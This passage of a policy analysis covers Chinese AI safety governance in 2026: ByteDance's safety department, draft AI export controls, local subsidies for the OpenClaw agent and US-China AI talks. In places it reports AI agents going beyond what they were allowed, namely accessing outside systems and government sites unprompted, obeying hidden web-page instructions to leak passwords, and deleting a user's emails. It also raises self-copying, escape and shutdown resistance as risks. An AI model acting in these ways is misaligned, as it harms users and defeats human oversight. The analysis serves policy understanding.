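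Chinese media described Seed as the country's first frontier laboratory to set up a separate department of this kind. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already had a centre for safe and trustworthy AI, so the claim makes more sense if it refers only to companies. Most Chinese developers had kept safety within their general compliance work. If the claim is correct, signatories of the 2024 pledge could apparently treat that arrangement as enough to meet its first commitment, which concerns safety teams.

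Lianhe Zaobao's report on ByteDance's new department mentions no government order. ITHome's *国内首家，字节 Seed 设立单独的大模型安全与对齐部门* ("First in China: ByteDance's Seed Sets Up a Separate Department for Model Safety and Alignment") reports it alongside recent incidents at American companies. On 30 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents might have affected the systems of more than a hundred organisations. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had tried, without instructions, to access American government websites. Anthropic's disclosure came too late to have prompted much of the planning for the department, but news of misbehaving agents had been coming out since July.

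Seed itself gave a commercial reason. Its recruitment post said that safety and alignment will determine whether companies can deploy models on a large scale, according to IT Masters Mag's *ByteDance crea equipo de seguridad de AI*. Recruitment posts are written to attract researchers, so this is weak evidence of the motive. The reason is plausible, though, because a business is unlikely to give an agent access to its accounts if the agent might ignore instructions.

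The work on weapons risks suggests foreign influence. No Chinese rule requires developers to test for these risks, but the large American laboratories test for them, and OpenAI also uses the word "preparedness" for this work. State influence is also possible. ByteDance attended the July meeting at the Commerce Ministry, and the cyberspace regulator and TC260 had both published advice on agents that year.

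### What the export controls change

On 16 October the ministries of commerce and science proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. The proposal would ban the export of six and require a licence to export the other 17, according to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The 17 include the weights and core technology of any large model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten.

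No released Chinese model is thought to reach the first threshold, and the largest used about a fifth of that computing power, according to ChinaTalk. Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models exceed the second. The third condition is much vaguer, because the draft doesn't say whose ranking counts and a model could qualify through its popularity or training efficiency as well as its overall performance.

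The Straits Times described the size limit as applying to models trained on "important data", an official category of sensitive information. The law firm reads the use of such data and model size as separate grounds for control, which would mean the draft covers more models.

How a model reaches foreigners makes a large difference under the draft.

| Route abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
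| Weights or research already public | No control |
| Use through an API, website or app | No control |
| New open release of a restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on a Chinese company's own overseas cloud | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model on a foreign customer's computers | Ordinary licence, unless an exception applies |
| Banned technology, such as AI that writes and alters malicious code | No export |

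The ministry said that automatic licences would "basically" let companies export as soon as they report (基本实现“即报即出”). Global Times' English-language *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* left out "basically". The word could matter because China has no established procedure for automatic licences for technology exports. For imported goods, they usually take ten working days, as Colville points out in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. He thinks the ministries mainly want to monitor open releases but have also given themselves a way to delay or block one later.

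On 17 November the list was still a draft, and only the duty to register before exporting was in force. DeepSeek and MiniMax complied quickly. By 22 October they had registered and gone ahead with open releases and overseas licensing, according to the account linked to the state broadcaster. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, but ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax Have Completed Registration, Open-Sourcing and Overseas Licensing") says they completed registration (登记). A company that registers tells the ministry what it is doing, whereas approval would mean the ministry had judged the export and could have refused it.

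Analysts disagree about what this means for open-weight models. CNAS saw a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for them, while Concordia AI wrote in a headline that the controls were not the end of open weights. The early registrations support Concordia AI's view, but two quick cases under a temporary procedure don't show how officials would treat a model with 10 trillion parameters. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* suggests that Beijing may regulate open models by level of risk, which would fit the draft's division of technology into free, licensed and banned categories.

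The draft could even speed up some releases. ChinaTalk notes that companies have a reason to publish large models before the final list takes effect, because the draft exempts anything already public. Companies that rush to publish would have less time to test their models.

The ministry justified the controls partly by the risk of "technology getting out of control" (技术失控), the phrase Xi used in his January speech. The ministry's passage also covers medicine and solar panels, so the phrase alone is weak evidence of concern about AI. The banned list is better evidence because, according to Colville, it covers highly capable systems that write and run malicious code, escape from isolated test environments or copy themselves. These are among the dangers TC260 has described in its non-binding Framework.

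But the ban would apply only to exports. A Chinese company could still build such a system and use it at home, where it might escape just as easily. The draft would also grant automatic licences to open releases, even though developers have the least control over a system once it is openly released. Apart from the items on hacking, the draft is therefore better suited to protecting valuable technology and monitoring exports than to keeping AI under human control.

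### Have the models become safer?

A company can create a department or delay a release without making its models any safer. Concordia AI tries to measure how safe models are through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which evaluates leading models independently of their developers and tracks their risks with a set of indices.

In its report for the first quarter of 2026, published on 29 May, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. This main finding is about frontier models in general, so it doesn't show how Chinese companies compare with foreign ones.

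The pattern would make sense if developers mostly work on problems that somebody checks. Developers have long trained models to refuse harmful requests, and regulators and customers can easily check this by trying a few. Testing whether an agent would resist shutdown takes more effort, and no Chinese company had to pass such a test before launching a product.

The report came out before Xi's warnings about loss of control were public, so its result is weak evidence of whether those warnings worked. It is better evidence that TC260's voluntary 2024 Framework had not yet changed much.

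Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. On 12 August, the company reported that the risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could come from changes to the platform, so the old and new numbers may not be comparable. Risk can also rise while safeguards stay the same if the models become more capable.

Concordia AI co-wrote the yellow and red lines and runs the platform, and one of its researchers praised Z.ai's delay, so these are not three independent opinions. Its work is valuable partly because few others in China publish anything similar.

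### How to tell the explanations apart

The state's binding rules explain what the companies did about human-like agents and export registration, and when they did it. The voluntary steps by Z.ai, Moonshot and ByteDance came within about ten weeks of each other. By then Xi had spoken, the ministry had held its meeting, American agents had caused incidents and Chinese models had become much better at hacking. The timing fits almost any explanation for the voluntary steps, so choosing between explanations requires other evidence.

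| Explanation | What else should be true | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The state's words | Companies with weaker models take similar steps after the same speech | Internal plans that cite the speech or a meeting with officials |
| Customers | Safeguards appear first in products for cautious business clients | Contracts and security questionnaires |
| Foreign rules and pressure | Companies with many foreign users act first, or protect foreign versions more | Differences between versions; letters from foreign regulators |
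| The model's own capability | Measures follow a worrying test result, and weaker models come out as usual | Dated test results and release decisions |

What the companies' models can do best explains which risk the companies chose to act on. Xi and TC260 had talked about loss of control, but Z.ai and Moonshot both acted on hacking, where their own tests showed large gains. If they had mainly wanted to echo the leadership, they could have announced a test of whether their agents stop when told to. ByteDance's department comes closer to the official concern with agents, but it had so far announced only plans.

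The state may have had more influence on what the companies said in public. A developer that has just heard officials discuss a ban on open releases benefits from announcing its precautions, even if its engineers had already decided on them. That would help explain why Z.ai gave a safety reason for a delay that another company might have treated as an ordinary part of a launch.

The influence of foreign pressure is harder to separate from that of customers, because foreign users matter so much to these companies. Some laboratory leaders told Graylin and colleagues in July that the government wasn't pressing them to stop releasing their model weights, although the Commerce Ministry had met three large developers that month. These leaders may not have known about the talks, or they may have expected the milder rules that the ministry later proposed.

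Future releases will provide better evidence. If Z.ai holds back the weights of its next model even though the model's hacking scores have barely changed, capability will no longer explain the delay. If a developer with few foreign customers and no known contact with the ministry postpones a model after a bad test, pressure from customers or officials is unlikely to explain the delay.

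## What happens when safety warnings meet the drive to adopt AI?

In March 2026, several local governments in China offered money to companies that used an AI agent called OpenClaw, while national security agencies were warning about the software. Most of the offers and warnings have exact dates, so readers can check what officials could have known when they acted.

### What OpenClaw does

The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026). The open-source software runs on the user's own computer and connects to a large language model such as ChatGPT or Claude. OpenClaw carries out the actions the model selects, such as answering emails, managing a calendar or booking a hotel. Users can add functions by installing plugins called "skills". The logo is a lobster,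 so Chinese users called setting up an OpenClaw agent "raising a lobster".

IMDA, a Singaporean regulator, attributes much of OpenClaw's popularity to its access to local files, its links to messaging apps and its long-term memory. The same access makes it riskier than a chatbot, because an agent that misunderstands a request may delete a folder rather than just give a bad answer. IMDA notes that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls, so users have to set limits themselves.

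Attackers can hide instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page may obey them and hand over a password. They can also publish skills that steal data. Some owners leave their agents exposed without knowing it. Shanghai Jian Qiao University warned in an undated notice, *关于OpenClaw智能体软件的安全使用提示* ("Notice on the Safe Use of OpenClaw Agent Software"), that older versions of OpenClaw accepted connections from other computers by default. According to monitoring data the university cited, more than 340,000 installations worldwide were exposed to the public internet.

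An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Fudan University describes a professional whose OpenClaw agent was deleting her emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to rush to her computer. A later analysis suggested that the number of emails had caused OpenClaw to compress its information and lose her original instruction.

### Two months of warnings and encouragement

The first official warning appeared on 5 February in the industry ministry's vulnerability database, which cited "relatively high security risks" in some versions, AI Safety in China reported. Technical staff use such databases to find what they need to patch, but a city district official who promotes industry would have little reason to read one.

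In March the central government also promised to promote agentic AI, support open-source AI and keep improving governance, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026). It did so during the yearly meetings of the national legislature and its advisory body. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu launched their own agent products. One Friday that month, nearly 1,000 people queued outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have its engineers install OpenClaw on their laptops, Fortune (2026) reported.

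CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, issued its alert on the evening of 10 March. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" and warned that attackers who got in could easily take full control of the system (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). It advised users to tighten network controls, manage plugin sources and install updates. AI Safety in China places the alert in mid-March, but the exact day matters because at least three local governments had published their offers by the end of 10 March.

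| Date in 2026 | Warnings and restrictions | Encouragement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | Industry ministry's database flags some versions | |
| 7 March | | Longgang district in Shenzhen publishes its draft offer |
| 9 March | | Wuxi's high-tech zone publishes a draft with security conditions |
| 10 March | CNCERT alert, in the evening | Longhua, another Shenzhen district, publishes its draft |
| 11 March | Bloomberg reports notices to state bodies and banks | |
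| 13 March | A centre under the police ministry warns of exposed installations | |
| 16 March | | Guangdong province publishes a plan for one-person AI companies |
| About 17 March | State security ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" | |
| 22 March | CNCERT guidelines for users, companies, cloud providers and developers | |
| 31 March | TC260 publishes a draft guide to deploying and using such agents | |

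In its manual, the Ministry of State Security warned that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation. The March warnings reached far more people than the February bulletin. WeChat users forwarded a People's Daily report on the CNCERT alert more than 100,000 times, and the phrase "safe lobster farming manual" passed a million views on the social platform RedNote. A district official could easily have missed the February bulletin but would probably have seen the March warnings.

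On 12 March, *Security calls for safe-clipping 'lobster' claws* (2026), in the state-run China Daily, called for safety but didn't ask readers to give up the agent. It welcomed the way agents let people without coding skills build applications.

### What local governments offered

Districts of Shenzhen and a high-tech zone in Wuxi proposed the subsidies in drafts for public comment, though some news reports attributed the subsidies to the cities themselves. Caixin Global's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026) confirms the dates for Longgang and Wuxi.

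Longgang wanted to attract "one-person companies", in which a single founder works with AI instead of employees. In its draft *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施* (2026) ("Measures to Support OpenClaw and One-Person Companies"), the Longgang District Government offered to repay up to 40% of what a company spent on buying or building OpenClaw agents, with a limit of 2 million yuan a year. It would also pay 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device that comes with the agent ready to use. Public funds would invest up to 10 million yuan in a start-up in exchange for a stake. Many reports mentioned this figure, but it isn't a grant.

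The district cited the AI Plus campaign but attached no security condition to using an agent. The closest provision in the draft is a promise to remove sensitive details from the public data, including medical data, that developers could use. A company would recover the same share of its costs whether or not it spent anything on security.

Other local governments did attach conditions, as Xinhua showed in a round-up of the drafts on 11 March.

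| Local government | Draft published | Largest sums | Security terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longgang district, Shenzhen | 7 March | 2 million yuan a year towards agents; 10 million in equity | None for agents |
| Wuxi high-tech zone | 9 March | 5 million for key technologies | Minimum permissions, no access to sensitive folders, attack drills, certification |
| Changshu | By 11 March | 3 million for platforms that install agents; 6 million for projects in official talent schemes | Certification service for plugins |
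| Hefei high-tech zone | By 11 March | 10 million | None in Xinhua's summary |

Wuxi would require cloud platforms to give OpenClaw only the permissions it needs, block it from sensitive folders and hold regular attack drills. It also wanted deployments to pass a test of compatibility with Chinese technology, to reduce supply-chain risk. The permission limits protect users from the agent, while the compatibility test is closer to the older meaning of "controllable", which was depending less on foreigners. Changshu offered to support a certification service that would keep the technology "safe and controllable", a phrase from AI Plus.

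Longhua made the largest offer, up to 20 million yuan for key projects, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026).

Longgang accepted comments on its draft until 6 April, according to The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns*. The draft left the starting date blank, and Longgang doesn't appear to have published a final or amended version or withdrawn the draft, so it is unknown whether any company received money under it. Wuxi's draft already included security conditions when it was published the day before the CNCERT alert, so they weren't a response to the alert.

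The provincial government still supported this kind of business after the alert. On 16 March Guangdong's planning agency issued a three-year plan to support one-person AI companies, according to *18 measures to boost OPC!* (2026). The plan covers such companies in general, so it is weaker evidence about OpenClaw itself.

### Restrictions in state offices and banks

While districts were offering money for OpenClaw, government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing it on office computers, according to *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Star. Several had to report existing installations to their superiors for security checks and possible removal. Some employees were not allowed to install it even on personal phones that used the company's network.

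The notices were private and Bloomberg's sources were unnamed. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (Parashuraman, 2026). The central bank separately warned about AI in finance, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines*. "Bans" in that headline goes a little further than Bloomberg's report, which described a ban for some employees and a warning for others.

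A government could keep OpenClaw off its employees' computers and still use an AI agent. Shenzhen Government Online described a "Government Lobster" that ran within the government's network and used its existing cloud security. This assurance came from the company that supplied the system, so it is weak evidence that the system was safe.

Longgang came closer to contradicting the notices by planning awards of up to 1 million yuan for OpenClaw demonstration projects in fields including government services and health care. In principle, a company could win an award for installing the agent in an office whose managers had recently told staff to remove it.

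### Did local officials ignore the warnings?

The dates don't support this explanation for the first offers. Longgang and Wuxi published their drafts before the CNCERT alert, and Longhua published on the same day. They may have ignored the February bulletin, but it covered only some versions, and Wuxi clearly had security in mind. Longgang has less excuse for apparently changing nothing afterward, because its comment period ran for almost four weeks after the alert.

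Officials may instead have read the warnings as advice on safe use, which is largely how the agencies wrote them. The Ministry of State Security named its manual after raising lobsters safely. The March guidelines, which CNCERT issued with an industry association, contain separate recommendations for four groups (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). TC260's draft guide covered every stage from installation to removal, as well as "shadow agents" that employees use without approval (MLex, 2026). TC260 probably wouldn't have explained how to install OpenClaw if it wanted to stop people using it. But the main warnings can't have prompted Wuxi's conditions, which came first and probably owe more to the February bulletin or to ordinary caution.

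The dates best fit different agencies pursuing different tasks. Xinhua credited Longgang's AI and robotics bureau, whose job is presumably to build up those industries, as one of its sources. CNCERT deals with cyberattacks, the Ministry of State Security with spies and subversion, and the central bank with finance. Each could do its usual work without disobeying anyone, so offers and warnings could come out on the same day. Support also continued after the alert, with Guangdong publishing its plan six days later. That support should have stopped if Beijing had first told everyone to promote the agent and then told everyone to be careful.

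Differences between agencies explain the OpenClaw episode better than differences between Beijing and the localities. China Policy's *China’s OpenClaw boom* describes a local push that met central caution, and Yuqi Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, similarly sees a local sprint within central limits. Cheng counted six districts that published drafts with almost identical measures within a single week, which suggests rivalry, and a district racing its neighbours has little time to consult a security agency. But the central government was also promoting agents that month, and a local government wrote some of the strictest conditions.

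Officials could have been pursuing their own tasks and also reading the warnings as advice. A final version of Longgang's measures would help show whether they read the warnings that way. If the district added security conditions, it probably took the warnings as advice that applied to its own work. If it left the text unchanged, it either ignored the warnings or thought security was someone else's responsibility.

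### After the craze

Global Voices reported that by April many users had lost interest because running an agent took too much time, skill and money. On 1 September, *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that the United States now had more installations than China. The warnings may have deterred some people, but cost and difficulty alone could explain much of the decline. Counts of OpenClaw installations may also miss people who moved to Tencent's or Alibaba's products.

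A product from an established company wasn't necessarily safer. Science and Technology Daily's *Preventing Safety Hazards in Utilizing Open-source AI Agent* (2026) quoted Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company Qihoo 360, on the risks of OpenClaw. A week earlier, his own company had made news for shipping an OpenClaw-based assistant with a private encryption key in the installation package. Attackers could use the key to intercept and alter users' communications, according to the OECD's *Chinese AI Security Firm Leaks SSL Private Key in OpenClaw-Based Product* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the organisation's incident monitor.

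The episode had a clearer effect on standards. On 20 March TC260 announced a working group on AI safety, chaired by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and on 4 April it listed agent safety among its priorities for the year. Concordia AI expects OpenClaw to speed up standards that China was already drafting. The CAC's guidelines on agents followed in May. But TC260 left commercial products out of its draft guide to OpenClaw-type agents, so the guide would do little for people who use an agent sold by a large company.

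### A consumer product and frontier risk

The woman who couldn't use her phone to stop her agent had lost control of an AI system in a small way. The danger could grow even if OpenClaw doesn't change, because a user can connect a more capable model and leave the agent's permissions as they are. In CAICT's early 2026 tests of agents on users' devices, the agents seldom produced harmful content, but many failed to reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. When a district pays companies to give agents access to their files and accounts, any model the companies connect later gets that access too.

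But most of the warnings were about familiar problems such as leaked data and malicious plugins. The harm fell mainly on people who had installed the agent, and they could remove it. CNCERT issued its alert 33 days after the first warning, and TC260 published its draft guide three weeks after that. This response was fairly quick for software that its owners can patch, but it would be much too slow for an agent that copies itself.

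Local officials would also play a much smaller part in an emergency involving a frontier model. They offered money for OpenClaw because it was already available and thousands of small companies might use it. If a laboratory found that its newest model resisted shutdown, the company and a few central ministries would decide what to do, probably before any district knew about it. The OpenClaw episode is therefore better evidence of how districts will treat the next popular agent than of how the central government would treat that laboratory.

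## Do the statements express fear of catastrophe, concern for political control, or diplomacy?

If a laboratory's newest model resisted shutdown, Beijing's response would depend partly on what its leaders fear. If they feared a catastrophe, they would want to stop the model first. If they worried mainly about the Party's control of information, they might leave a disobedient coding agent to the engineers. If they issue their warnings mainly to impress foreigners, they might first want to keep the incident secret.

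Foreign analysts have variously argued that the statements express fear of catastrophe, concern for political control, or diplomacy. Others care less about the motive than about whether China would sign an agreement. Both groups rely mostly on the same documents.

### The case for each reading

In 2024 Sheehan wrote that there was "mounting evidence" that China shared Western scientists' concern about extreme risks. His best evidence came from Chinese scientists. That March, senior Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing and recommended red lines that frontier AI development should not cross. The head of Zhipu (Z.ai) was among the signatories, and in May his company became the first Chinese developer to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge announced at a summit in Seoul. Sheehan was more cautious about China's leaders. He thought they were at least as worried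 about falling further behind the United States as about these risks, and he expected safety work to grow alongside the effort to catch up.

In 2025, Alex Colville of the China Media Project replied to Sheehan and to Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment. Singer had seen a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers in the safety pledge that Chinese companies made in December 2024. Colville compared the pledge with the official standard for chatbots. Ten of the pledge's 17 signatories had helped write the standard, so he treated it as a fair guide to what they meant by safety.

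One set of sample test questions, partly written by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public artwork as possible terrorism. Colville tried similar questions in English on three Chinese models. When he asked for exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture, Alibaba's model listed some, but the Zhipu and DeepSeek models listed none and instead produced praise for the government's work. The output of Zhipu's model also included a denial that there was any "democratization process" in Taiwan.

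A few questions to three models can't measure how common such answers are, but they show that the political rules affect models foreigners can use. The companies may still have meant more by safety than following those rules. Zhipu had to meet the political standard to offer a public chatbot in China, but no Chinese rule required it to sign the Seoul commitments.

Colville and Sheehan also disagree about what should count as a danger. Colville regards a state's use of AI to shape public opinion as a catastrophic risk in itself, so he might worry more about a model because it passed China's safety test. Sheehan could accept all of Colville's facts and still point out that the Central Committee's 2024 decision dealt with content separately from AI safety.

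MIRI's July 2026 memo collects Chinese statements as promising signs for international coordination. In 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who spoke at Davos in 2025, said reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", meaning an obvious danger that people ignore.

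Every government statement in the memo comes from a speech, meeting or document meant at least partly for foreigners, so the statements can't show whether officials say the same things at home. MIRI left out a speech, already printed in Qiushi, in which Xi warned the Politburo about technology getting out of control. That warning is better evidence because it is harder to dismiss as diplomacy.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, is the most sceptical. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he predicts that Beijing "will not negotiate in good faith on AI safety". He advises narrow talks and maximum pressure through export controls.

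Others think China's main aim is influence. A former Biden administration official told ChinaTalk that Beijing at first gave the Americans a "cold shoulder" on AI talks, partly because it resented export controls. The official said Beijing changed its approach after realising that the world expected the two strongest countries to lead, and that talking had little downside. This is one American's account of Chinese thinking, but the official took part in the effort to start talks.

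### What China has signed and proposed

China's international record should help to distinguish between these motives, because a government that only wants influence would avoid commitments that require it to give anything up. In the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Foreign Ministry supported discussions at the United Nations, the forum China usually prefers, about an international institution to govern AI.

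A few weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which the British government had organised outside the UN. The signatories acknowledged that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", according to Singer and colleagues. China thus accepted strong language about danger in a forum it did not control. But the declaration imposed no new requirements, and Sheehan notes that Chinese officials had often worried that other countries would shut China out of global rule-making. By signing, China kept a place in international talks on AI rules, whether or not its leaders believed the warning.

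In July 2025 China released its Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Foreign Ministry's text, as MIRI quotes it, calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework". Premier Li Qiang told the conference that countries should agree on a global framework as soon as possible. China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Xi and a vice-minister of foreign affairs repeated the proposal later that year. AI Safety in China noted at the time that details remained sparse.

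Founding an international body would give China influence even if the body did little about safety. However, a government that was afraid of AI would also want a large say in how other countries control it. The organisation would be better evidence of fear if its members had to report dangerous incidents or let outsiders test their models, because China would then have to accept the same obligations, whereas general support for cooperation requires very little of it.

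### An institute built to face abroad

The China AI Safety and Development Association is a clearer example of how two motives can combine in one organisation. After Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in late 2023, several Chinese groups hoped to become China's equivalent. During 2024, institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and new websites claimed to represent a national institute. The association that launched in Paris in February 2025 was a network of existing bodies, so the government did not have to choose among them.

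Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. The China Center for Information Industry Development, a body under the industry ministry, is a less expected member because it had done little international work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to provide support services or to speak for industry.

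The association's main job is to represent China in international discussions and to advise the government. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The Chinese association's website was only in English and gave an address at Tsinghua. The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order.

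The association's website is only in English, which is odd if it wants to change how Chinese companies test their models. Its lack of testing powers is weaker evidence against that aim than it seems, because several members already test models under their own names. Some of the people involved also have a role in domestic standards, even if the association doesn't. The head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, chairs TC260's working group on AI safety.

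Experts connected to the association had warned about catastrophe long before the association existed. The computer scientist Andrew Yao told the 2024 World AI Conference that if people did nothing, "we are going to be eliminated". Singer and colleagues concluded from dozens of interviews that such experts appear genuinely concerned, while the government probably backed the association mainly to take part in global discussions. The association gave the experts a platform and the government well-known representatives.

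At the launch, the association circulated a proposal for international cooperation. It called for early-warning thresholds for AI that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", which is more explicit than anything Xi has said publicly. It also called for a global ability to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models.

That goal is difficult to combine with open-weight models. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who became the association's public champion, defended open-source AI in an article that month. She accepted that open models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. Both points can be true, but a developer who learns of a problem in a released model can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

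### The talks with Washington

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. Six months later, Xi and President Biden agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons, but direct talks on AI safety then stopped for two years.

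US-China talks on AI resumed after Donald Trump's visit to Beijing on 13–15 May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent counted planned talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three main achievements, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. On 19 May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two "major AI powers" should work together to promote AI's development and governance, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reported.

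People's Daily welcomed cooperation in a commentary on 1 June but attached conditions, according to Trivium China's *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). Qiushi published Xi's January speech on the same day. Xi had apparently delivered it to the Politburo before the dialogue existed, although editors could have timed its publication to help the talks.

The first meeting under the new agreement took place in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry announced the meeting as part of US-China economic and trade consultations. UDN reported that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired it. Both men were there to negotiate on trade, so they could easily have discussed AI safety and tariffs on the same day.

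During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) calls the dialogue a dialogue on artificial intelligence. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

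The Xinhua announcement doesn't define "incident." If a Chinese model escaped from a laboratory without doing visible harm, officials would have to decide whether to tell a rival. Leaders who feared catastrophe would have a reason to report the escape early, since the model might reach foreign systems, while leaders concerned mainly with their image would be tempted to wait.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

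Trump and Xi nevertheless had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", in Xinhua's words as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

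The next day Bessent told CNBC that both presidents had also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. He added that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Without a text, the two armed forces could disagree about which decisions the agreement covers.

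UDN reported that the governments had confirmed 27 November for the next round. In a 24 November op-ed in Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, Gilad Abiri suggested that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the round took place. It may have happened quietly, or the chip dispute may have delayed it. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

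China's behaviour during these months fits the influence reading fairly well. It treated AI as one part of its relationship with the United States, in which it badly wanted to stop further chip restrictions. But the United States also ran the talks through its Treasury secretary and kept praising its lead in AI, and few people would conclude from this that no American official fears a catastrophe.

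### AI safety in parallel

*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", a way for the two countries to cooperate that doesn't require them to trust each other. Each government would make its own AI safer, whatever the other does, because it believes its own security depends on it. Officials and outside experts from both countries would then share limited information about new threats and how to test for them. For example, they might compare ways to check whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade a human operator.

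Some of this information could also help a rival build more powerful AI, so Sheehan suggests comparing how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. He would want even an adversary to use a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. These numbers are only illustrative, since there is no agreed scale for safety or capability. When sharing a method seems too risky, he suggests discussing the general approach to testing instead.

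The meetings would also help each side judge the other. If American officials know nothing about Chinese safeguards, they will probably assume there are none and feel pressure to move faster, and Chinese officials may do the same. Sheehan doesn't expect the Americans to believe a Chinese official who says he takes a risk "very seriously". But he thinks that in a long technical conversation, each side can soon tell whether the other has thought about the problem and worked on safeguards.

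Sheehan opposes offering China chips in exchange for safety promises. He argues that governments make progress on safety only if they want it, and that a half-hearted concession won't work. He says the Americans should walk away if Chinese officials only want to bargain. McGuire also doesn't want to relax chip controls, so they disagree mainly about what would get China to act. Sheehan thinks fear of dangerous AI can already give China a reason to act, while McGuire thinks only pressure will change its calculations.

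Bessent's plan to exchange testing practices is close to Sheehan's proposal, but the trade setting makes it harder to keep bargaining out. Officials may also understand a risk without acting on it. A Chinese or American official could explain loss of control well and then return to an agency whose main task is to speed up AI adoption. Sheehan admits that parallel action might not be enough as the technology advances.

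### What each reading predicts

These readings are easier to compare by what they predict inside China.

| Reading | Domestic rules | Budgets | Behaviour | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of catastrophe above all | Compulsory tests for weapons help and loss of control | Large sums for safety research and testing | Officials hold back dangerous models | Mostly failed: tests exist, but no general duty to pass them |
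| Concern tied to competition (Sheehan) | Mostly guidance, with binding rules where they don't slow progress much | Safety spending grows but stays far behind development | Safety work rises without a slowdown | Held for rules and behaviour; budgets unclear |
| Political control (China Media Project) | The strictest rules cover content | Money goes first to monitoring information | Regulators neglect risks with no political side | Held for most rules, less well for behaviour |
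| Bid for influence | Strong words abroad, few duties at home | Money for conferences and outward-facing bodies | China offers safety in return for chips or status | Held for the association and Geneva; Xi's January speech counts against it |
| Readiness for an agreement (MIRI) | Rules that a treaty could build on | Money for checking compliance | China accepts costly limits if others do | Talks have begun; costly limits untested |

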